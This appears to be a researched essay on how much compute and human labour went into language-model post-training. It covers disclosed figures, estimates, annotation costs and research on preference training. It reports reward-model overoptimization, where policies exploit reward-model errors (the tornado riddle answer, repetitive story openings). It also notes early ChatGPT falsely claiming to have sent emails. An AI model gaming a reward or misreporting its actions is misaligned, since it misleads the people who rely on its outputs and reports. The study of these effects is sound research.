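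When a developer mixes typical fine-tuning material into pretraining, the compute used on it is counted as pretraining. OpenAI put part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's pretraining mix, although exercises with worked solutions are typically used for supervised fine-tuning. The leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens also includes some fine-tuning data, according to The Decoder.

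### GPT-4 after its release

Although post-training used a small share of the compute, Schulman credited it with most of GPT-4's gain in Elo score. Patel observed that the current GPT-4 scored about a hundred points higher than the original and asked whether post-training explained all of the difference. Schulman answered, "Yeah, most of that is post-training." Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of a hundred points means winning about 64% of them. OpenAI had credited GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining, which is compatible with Schulman's answer because exams and human preferences measure different things.

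Schulman attributed the improvement mostly to data, including its quality and quantity, further rounds of deploying the model and collecting new data, and changes in the kind of annotation. He said these together gave "a pretty good effective compute increase," meaning that the improvement was as large as one would expect from training with more compute, whether or not OpenAI used more. He also gave an example of how little data it could take to change a model's behavior. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car, and about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem, including for abilities the examples didn't cover.

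Part of the hundred points may have come from pretraining. By May 2024 OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which *Compute-intensive models* lists as a separate, possibly smaller model with its own compute estimate. If OpenAI had pretrained it separately, the models being compared differed in pretraining as well as post-training. Schulman credited post-training with "most" of the gain, not all of it, and later in the interview he said both stages had brought a lot of progress on human preferences.

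Patel asked Schulman whether the division of compute would shift significantly toward post-training. "There are some arguments for that," Schulman replied, and added, "Right now it's a pretty lopsided ratio." This is the closest thing to a statement about the post-training share from someone who had seen OpenAI's numbers. His argument for a shift was that a model's own output is better than most of what is on the web, so at some point it makes more sense for the model to learn by thinking for itself than by imitating web pages. But he predicted only that OpenAI would "probably" increase the amount of compute it put into post-training. The share would not rise if pretraining compute grew at least as fast.

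## What developers of open models reported, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI kept its numbers private, but several developers that released their models' weights for download also published long technical reports. These describe post-training in far more detail than OpenAI did for GPT-4, often including the number of examples and the learning rate, but they rarely give the amount of compute used. Of the five releases in the table below, only DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came with a total for post-training compute.

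Most of these developers replaced PPO, partly or wholly, with simpler methods. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on that answer as in SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without generating new answers during training.

| Model | Date | Pretraining compute | Post-training recipe | Post-training compute disclosed | Share of pretraining |
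|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP; 1.72 million A100 GPU-hours | SFT, then five versions of RLHF, mostly by rejection sampling, with PPO added at the end | not disclosed | unknown |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | two stages of SFT, one of DPO, three rounds of a DPO variant | not disclosed | unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | six rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO | not disclosed | unknown |
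| Tülu 3 70B (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, spent by Meta | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 3,200 H100 GPU-hours for SFT | at most 0.05% of FLOP for SFT |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP; 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 5,000 H800 GPU-hours | 0.19% of GPU-hours |

Meta reported the FLOP figure for Llama 3.1. The other FLOP figures come from applying the 6N rule to the published parameter and token counts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also reports a total of 3,311,616 GPU-hours, which covers only the pretraining of four models of different sizes.

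### Estimates for the models without a total

The published details are enough to set rough limits on some of the missing figures, most easily for Nemotron-4. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) lists 800,000 coding examples used once, 200,000 general examples used three times, 160,000 preference pairs for DPO, and 300,000 pairs for each of the three later rounds. Suppose each preference round was a single pass and every answer, with its prompt, filled the model's 4,096-token window. At 6N FLOP per token for SFT and 8N for the preference stages, which also need a frozen reference copy of the model, these stages together would have taken 0.19% of the pretraining compute. At a more realistic 1,000 tokens per prompt and answer, they would have taken about 0.05%.

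The same method gives a very low upper limit for SFT on Llama 2. Meta's contractors wrote 27,540 examples, and the model went through them twice. Even at 4,096 tokens each, that is 0.01% of the 2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Meta used more compute to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with the same architecture as the chat model. One pass of a 70-billion-parameter reward model over Meta's own 1.4 million comparisons, at about 800 tokens for each of the two answers, would have used 0.11% of the pretraining compute. Meta retrained the reward models as new comparisons arrived. Ten such passes, one for each reward model in each of the five rounds, would come to 1.1%, although the early rounds had much less data. A complete estimate would also require the number of prompts used for rejection sampling.

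Post-training compute is harder to estimate for Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes the SFT data in percentages and average lengths, and the only large count it gives is of more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. Code made up about 15% of the main SFT mix. If those examples were all the code in it, the mix held about 18 million examples, or 15 billion tokens, and one pass would have taken 0.1% of the pretraining compute. Six rounds of that size would have taken 0.6%. These estimates are little better than guesses, since Meta may have spread the coding examples over several rounds or used much other code. They also exclude DPO, which would add to the total.

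Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3* that SFT of the 70-billion-parameter model took 50 hours on 64 H100 chips. The team at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and trained on about 940,000 prompts, using each twice. Even if every example had reached the 4,096-token limit, SFT would have used 0.05% as many tokens as the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta had pretrained the model. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $6,400.

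All of these estimates for training on fixed examples are below one percent, and most are far below, except the one that assumes ten passes for Llama 2's reward models. They support the usual figure more as a rough upper limit for the final training run than as a typical value. Pretraining also grew from 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1, so a post-training recipe of the same size would have used a smaller share of compute, as InstructGPT's recipe would have if applied to GPT-4.

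### DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 GPU-hours

Only DeepSeek reported enough to calculate post-training's share of compute directly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the model's 2.788 million GPU-hours into 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training therefore used 0.18% of the total, or 0.19% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Because DeepSeek rounded to the nearest thousand, the second figure could be anywhere from 0.17% to 0.21%. Post-training's share of FLOP was probably smaller, at about 0.1% if it used the chips half as efficiently as pretraining did.

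Pretraining took 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Post-training used 5,000 GPU-hours, which would have taken less than two and a half hours on the full cluster.

Both numbers are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the model's size and data and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours of training, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The 5,000 GPU-hours reported for post-training also fit the recipe, which included two passes of SFT on 1.5 million examples. At DeepSeek's pretraining speed of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, SFT would have taken about 540 GPU-hours if the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, leaving about 4,500 for reinforcement learning. SFT alone would have used all 5,000 only if the examples had averaged more than 9,000 tokens.

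DeepSeek also chose a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute than PPO. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. That average replaces the value model that PPO needs.

The main reason for the low figure, however, is that DeepSeek used other models to produce much of the post-training data. For mathematics, programming and logic, it started with answers from an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. These were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek first trained a separate expert model for each field, using both SFT and reinforcement learning, on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's. After hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, the experts checked their own work as R1 did but still wrote concisely. DeepSeek then used the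 experts to generate answers and kept the good ones for training V3. For creative writing and simple questions, an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated the answers and human annotators verified them.

DeepSeek writes that its total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. The total does not include the training of R1, and almost certainly does not include the training of the experts. The 5,000 hours appear to include two passes over finished examples and one run of reinforcement learning.

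DeepSeek tested the effect of the expert data on V2.5 by training one version on ordinary short solutions and another on data from the experts. The second version scored 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 74.6% for the first. On a programming test, it scored 37.4% compared with 31.1%. Its answers to the mathematics problems were also twice as long. A model can thus gain considerable reasoning ability in a post-training run that takes almost no compute, provided that someone has already spent the compute to train the teacher.

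DeepSeek-V3 is a poor example of how little compute post-training used before reasoning models, because it came out three months after o1 and was trained partly on output from a reasoning model, although it wasn't one itself.

### Other models' work

Every developer in the table relied on other models in this way to some extent. Over 98% of Nvidia's data for SFT and preference training was synthetic. Nvidia first generated data with an outside model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and used it to align an unfinished checkpoint of Nemotron-4. It then used the aligned checkpoint to generate better data, and repeated the process with a later checkpoint. The estimate of 0.05–0.19% covers only the final model. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to write many of their answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the solutions to their programming problems, so OpenAI and Anthropic did that computing and the Tülu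 team paid to use their models.

Meta generated training answers for Llama 3.1 with its own models, which probably took more compute than training on the results. During rejection sampling, the model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept one. An average SFT example had 846 tokens, 310 of them in the final answer. Training on it once takes about 5,100N FLOP, where N is the model's parameter count. Writing 10 answers of 310 tokens takes 6,200N, and writing 30 takes 18,600N. If the reward model was as large as the main model, scoring them would have taken another 17,000N to 51,000N. Including generation and scoring would then multiply the compute for such an example by between 5 and 15. Meta used some examples several times, which would lower the ratio, but an SFT estimate based only on the finished dataset still leaves out most of the compute.

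For Llama 2, Meta did rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on that model's best answers. The post-training share of the 7-billion-parameter model would look tiny if it left out the compute used to generate those answers.

One of the helper models Meta trained for Llama 3.1 may have taken more than 1% as much compute as pretraining, which is the most a one percent rule allows for all post-training. To collect better programming data, Meta branched a copy off the main pretraining run and trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly code. If this "code expert" had 405 billion parameters, its extra training took 6.4% as much compute as pretraining the released model. If it had 70 billion, the figure is 1.1%. The extra training was next-token prediction, but it was meant to improve post-training, and Meta's report defines post-training as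 any training outside pretraining. Meta also made a second expert for languages other than English.

The other models' shares depend just as much on where post-training is taken to begin. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron-4 on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion with more weight on its best sources, including a few question-and-answer examples of the kind used in alignment. Counting that last trillion as post-training would give a share above 12%. Adding DeepSeek's long-text stage to its post-training would raise the share from 0.19% to 4.7%.

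### What the annotators cost

FLOP counts leave out human work. Meta's contractors produced 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers averaging 234 tokens each, chose the better one and rated how much better it was. Many comparisons were part of longer conversations, averaging about four turns.

Meta did not publish what it paid for this labor, but at a few dollars per comparison it would have cost as much as pretraining. Pretraining all four Llama 2 models would have cost $6.6 million in chip time at $2 per GPU-hour, the rent that DeepSeek assumed for its own, newer chips. The comparisons would have matched that total at $4.67 each, or the cost of pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model alone at $2.43 each. Several minutes of a trained person's time, plus their employer's margin, could easily cost that much.

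Annotation very probably cost more than compute in Llama 2's post-training, and it may have cost about as much as pretraining. One percent of the $6.6 million is $66,000, and even at $1 per comparison, Meta would have spent more than 20 times that amount on comparisons.

These comparisons also went out of date. A reward model becomes unreliable when the chat model's answers no longer resemble those the reward model learned from, so Meta collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues describe the chat model as the product of several months of work, "requiring significant computational and annotation resources." This suggests that post-training took substantial resources, at least if one counts more than the final run.

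For Llama 3.1, Meta again gathered new comparisons in each of the six rounds, and annotators could now also rewrite the better answer. The conversations were longer, at around 1,040 tokens per example, compared with 800 for Llama 2. Each judgment therefore probably took more time, but a comparable price can't be calculated without a count of the comparisons.

Nvidia used about 20,000 human-annotated examples for Nemotron-4, half for SFT and half for its reward model and preference training. That is about one-seventieth of the number of comparisons used for Llama 2. Nvidia replaced most of the human judgment with a 340-billion-parameter reward model and most of the human writing with other language models. This shifted some of the cost from annotation to compute, but no published figure includes that compute cost.

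DeepSeek reported that, at $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000 and pretraining cost $5.3 million. But GPU rental can be a misleading measure of total cost. If annotators had verified just 100,000 of the 1.5 million SFT examples at ten cents each, their pay would have equaled the entire reported cost of post-training.

### Runs that nobody released

Post-training also takes repeated attempts. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with three random seeds, which change, for example, the order of the examples. Average scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a wide spread for runs that differed only by chance, and the team kept the best. If each run took as long as the reported one, the three used 9,600 GPU-hours instead of the 3,200 needed for one. Before that, the team had tried several data mixtures and searched for a good learning rate. On the largest version,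 with 405 billion parameters, they stopped reinforcement learning early because they ran out of compute.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model, gives a reason for this repetition. The theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed than that of pretraining, so the developers had to experiment to find good settings for each new base model. They ran each stage several times, and post-training took about nine days, including time spent testing the candidates and delays from an unstable cluster.

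Even otherwise careful accounts omit some of the compute used. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 GPU-hours for the released reinforcement learning run, but its table excludes tests, retries, discarded runs and the generation of translated data.

Company spending provides the best evidence on the size of this hidden part. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed how much they had spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each company's released models, and did the same for OpenAI using an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

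| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The percentages are very uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model and would fall to about 12% without it. The percentages also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of FLOP is smaller than their share of spending.

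Denain and Wu don't divide the experiments between pretraining and post-training, so their figures don't show how much post-training cost in total. OpenAI's final runs cost around $500 million. If post-training accounted for one percent of that, its final runs cost $5 million. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the remaining $4.5 billion went to post-training experiments and data, those would have cost $450 million, or 90 times as much. Pretraining has its own experiments, so counting experiments for both stages might change the ratio between them far less.

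Post-training before reasoning models therefore used little compute, and the final run cost little money, but the work behind that run was expensive. For Llama 2, the annotators alone probably cost many times more than the chips used in post-training. The later models replaced some of that labor with teacher models, expert models and discarded answers, which their developers did not count. It is unknown whether the full cost came close to that of pretraining, because none of the four developers published what they spent on people or on failed attempts.

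## Why more preference training stopped paying, 2022 to 2024

A longer RLHF run would have used little compute next to pretraining, so compute alone does not explain why developers kept the runs short. Past a certain point, more training against a reward model stopped improving the answers and could make them worse. OpenAI had already seen its smallest InstructGPT model stop improving by 256,000 episodes. This happens mainly because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model trained hard enough against it learns to exploit its errors.

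### Rising reward, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiment needed far too many comparisons for people to make, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its score as the definition of true quality. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of those judgments to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with PPO against the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score, which was not used in the PPO training.

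They also tried a simpler method, in which the language model writes many answers and the small reward model picks one. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge." Given 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. It scored the tornado almost four times as high as the sponge, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions are erratic (given 30,000 answers, it picked a tolerable one about a pothole), but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. For reinforcement learning the curve is:

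R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and the logarithm is natural. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best. It can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

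The slope of the curve, α − β log d − β, is zero at log d = α/β − 1. Quality peaks there, with a gain of βd. Beyond the peak the gain shrinks, and it reaches zero at log d = α/β, or about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at log d = 1, or d ≈ 2.72. In the experiments, the small reward model's own score grew roughly in proportion to d, so this example sets it to 1.2d.

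| d | KL divergence (d²) | Reward model's score | True gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 8.9 | 0.00 |

Between the peak and the last row, the reward nearly triples while the model loses all its earlier gains, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the run was going well.

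The law also implies strongly diminishing returns before the peak. At a fraction x of the peak distance, the model has x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps, and therefore to compute. A run a quarter as long as the best one would therefore get about 60% of the peak gain, a run half as long about 85%, and a run twice as long about 61%.

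### What moved the peak

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score them higher, and it continues to do so after the language model has started to write answers that are far too long. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the decline. If half the variation in its scores were noise, half of every extra point of reward would still reflect real improvement, and quality would keep rising, only more slowly.

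Larger reward models withstood optimization better. As they grew, α stayed about the same and β fell steadily. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raise the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so a larger one isn't always available.

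More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once used more compute but left the gold score unchanged, whereas using four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting this far. In these experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty made the model stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty prevents the damage from training too long but doesn't make longer training worthwhile.

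The gold model was itself a reward model, and the smaller ones may have shared some of its errors. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what they want. Both limitations probably make overoptimization look milder than it is with real people.

### The supply of human judgment

One remedy is to train in rounds with fresh comparisons, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT and Meta for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues calculated from their law that, if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gain. Running k rounds and stopping each at its peak would therefore give k times the gain of one round.

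In practice, the returns from repeated rounds of RLHF shrink. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds on a 410-million-parameter model, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but for most variants the gains diminished after the third, and a little remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. These models were tiny, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large ones.

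Every round also needed more human labeling, which was expensive, as Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons showed, and noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had one right verdict and labelers erred independently, each labeler would have been wrong about one time in six. Some of the disagreement probably reflected real differences in taste, which more careful labeling would not remove. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the verdicts of labelers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those of other labelers, so they predicted a labeler's verdicts about as well as another labeler would.

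The human judgments behind InstructGPT's reward model also contained little information. Even if labelers had ranked the maximum of nine answers every time, with ties allowed, all 33,000 rankings would have fit in less than 100 kilobytes. Each episode of reinforcement learning produced a new answer but no new human judgment.

A recent result suggests that the amount of data limits the gain from preference training more than label noise does. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law in which the best achievable gain grows only as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They tested how the gain depends on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The gain still grew slowly when a third of the labels were randomly reversed, although the law fit slightly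 less well.

Under this law, making use of twice the KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 30,000 to 900 million. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 10 million would raise the best gain by only about a third. The law's exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The tests selected or reweighted answers the model had already written instead of training the model, so the numbers may not carry over to PPO.

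High-quality prompts can also be scarce. In an experiment in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the proportion of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the model noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to this scarcity.

### One short answer, one score

The task format limited the compute each episode could use. An InstructGPT episode ended after one answer and one score, so the model could not try something, see the result and correct itself.

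With an average prompt and the 100-token answer assumed earlier, such an episode is 266 tokens long. A reasoning model of the same size that writes 10,000 tokens uses about 38 times as much compute per episode. Developers could not get the same effect by making a chatbot's answers longer, because people don't want 10,000-token answers to ordinary questions. Rewarding length is also one of the errors that overoptimization exploits.

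A single score also provides little information for training, because it rates the whole answer without identifying which sentences were good or bad. The algorithm has to infer that from the scores of many answers.

### Methods that skip generation

From 2023, developers could train on preferences without reinforcement learning by using DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from a known result about RLHF: for a reward r and a KL penalty of strength λ, the best possible model π gives answer y to prompt x the probability

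π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

A language model therefore implies a reward for every answer, which depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. The usual formula for training a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards, so DPO can use the implied rewards in that formula and train the language model directly. If λ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, the formula gives an 80% chance that people prefer the better answer. Training raises this probability for the pairs in the dataset.

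DPO needs no separate reward or value model, so it takes about 8N FLOP per token, compared with 20N for PPO when both of those models are full size. It also skips generation, which is slow.

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Hu, Tao and colleagues at Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 samples. PPO took 730 GPU-hours on A100 chips, while their own method, conditional alignment, took 65, including the time to prepare and score the data. Conditional alignment is an offline method, but unlike DPO, it writes the reward model's score into each prompt during training. In use, the prompt asks for a high score.

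If both runs processed similar amounts of text, the difference in FLOPs explains only a factor of 2 to 2.5 in that elevenfold gap. The rest would come from the PPO system's inefficient use of its chips, which often sat idle until others finished. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully optimized the system, so a better one would have narrowed the gap. The two models were about equal in quality, with average GPT-4 ratings on 160 prompts of 7.02 out of 10 for PPO and 7.06 for conditional alignment, compared with 6.45 after SFT alone. Two other offline methods in the same study took no more chip time than conditional alignment but scored below SFT.

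Such savings lowered the post-training share, but they don't explain why it was low even without them. At 12.5% utilization, the 730 hours of PPO come to about 10^20 FLOP, or 0.2% of the FLOP used to pretrain that model. A developer could have used the savings for more preference training if more of it had helped.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization. Its inventors had wondered whether a slight drop in performance late in training was an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula, d(α − β log d), fits the results of DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance can start to decline before the first pass through the training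 data is complete.

### A direct test of scaling

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI tested the question directly in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024). They trained more than 20 models, using more than 200,000 prompts and language models and reward models of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. About 40% of the data was general chat, and the rest was mathematics and programming, where the reward model learned from answers labelled correct or incorrect. They varied the sizes of the language model and reward model, the amount of data, and the number of answers the language model wrote to each prompt.

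The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge after PPO.

| Training | Reward model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.7 |
| PPO, 4 answers per prompt | 9 billion | 52.3 |
| PPO, 16 answers per prompt | 9 billion | 53.0 |
| PPO, 4 answers per prompt | 32 billion | 53.5 |
| PPO, 16 answers per prompt | 32 billion | 53.6 |

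Going from 4 answers to 16 takes about four times the compute. It added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. Switching to the large reward model at 4 answers added 1.2 points with a smaller increase in compute. By the rules above, that switch takes about 1.3 times the FLOP if only the reward model grows and 2.3 times if the value model grows with it. But the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of how well answers suit people's preferences.

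More prompts did not help much. The reward climbed steadily throughout training, while scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly at the start and then flattened. Larger language models also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter language model to 1.9 for the largest. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with two much smaller models. This pattern is especially discouraging for a developer with a big model, since each training token also takes more compute.

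Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, and they suspect that inaccurate reward models are the cause. Their evidence comes from one family of models and one set of training recipes.

### Whether developers stopped too early

Developers may also not yet have found out how to get larger gains from preference training. One of Hou and colleagues' own results supports this. Scores improved considerably more when the reward model picked the best of several answers than when PPO trained the model on the same number of answers. The reward model could therefore select better answers than PPO trained the model to write, so some of the shortfall came from the training method. Developers had also saved compute on the reward model, the part that mattered most, as OpenAI did by using a small one for InstructGPT.

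The shortage of labels was easier to fix. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a language model instead of people to choose between answers. Models trained on its choices did about as well at summarization and at helpful and harmless dialogue as models trained on human labels. The method worked to some extent even when the labeling model was the same one about to be trained.

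AI labels made comparisons cheap, but a reward model trained on them still only approximates human judgment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but if a labeling model consistently prefers, say, a confident tone, more labels only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. AI feedback therefore removed much of the limit on labeling but did not prevent overoptimization.

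Work since 2025 has shown that better reward models do produce further gains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using language models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges. They measured the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. For a 4-billion-parameter writer, replacing a judge of the same size with the 14-billion-parameter one raised the writer's rating by 163 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. A judge can therefore usefully be several times larger than the model it trains.

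The same study also shows how hard it is to tell whether a judge is good. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, yet the models trained with them wrote worse in seven of eight settings. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the best-rated model's stories began with the same line. The gold judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories written by people, evidently did not penalize this repetition. A small check with a different judge was inconclusive, and no people rated the stories.

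Other researchers have tried to learn more from each human judgment. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) converted written feedback into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code is readable. Reward models trained on these questions outperformed conventional ones trained on matching data. A narrow question makes it harder for a model to raise its score through something irrelevant, such as length.

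The rival explanation is therefore partly right. Developers could have gained more from preference training before 2024, mostly by using larger reward models and better labels. But none of these experiments shows that running reinforcement learning for longer would, on its own, have kept improving models, and all of them used far less compute than pretraining.

The largest test of reward-model data also suggests that scaling helps most clearly where an answer can be right or wrong. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers, and the larger ones also got better at recognizing correct solutions in mathematics and programming. Neither more data nor larger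 models brought a clear improvement on matters of taste. For many tasks with right or wrong answers, an automatic check can replace the reward model.

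## Does post-training teach or only draw out? The debate from 2023

The limits of reward models explain why longer preference training stopped helping, but not how a run using one percent of the compute could turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. One answer is that pretraining had already supplied the abilities and post-training only had to draw them out. Researchers began testing this idea on chat assistants in 2023, and began much the same argument about reasoning models in 2025.

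### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

The team, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, using no reward model or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest. They varied the prompts but kept the answers in a consistent style. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, and the model trained on them at most 15 times. LLaMA's pretraining had covered 1.4 trillion tokens, so this post-training took about 0.0008% as much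 compute as pretraining, roughly a two-thousandth of InstructGPT's share.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

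Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT's grades for its responses did not improve. Adding 30 conversations, a kind of data LIMA's training set had lacked, raised the proportion of excellent replies in test chats from 45% to 76%.

LIMA was less reliable than commercial products. Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. A comparison of typical answers gives little weight to such failures, but developers do larger post-training runs partly to prevent them.

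### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how post-training changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model (the same model before post-training) the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token.

The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank," "However" and the openings of refusals and safety warnings. Most of the words that carried the facts were ones the base model would have chosen too. The two models also differed less as an answer went on.

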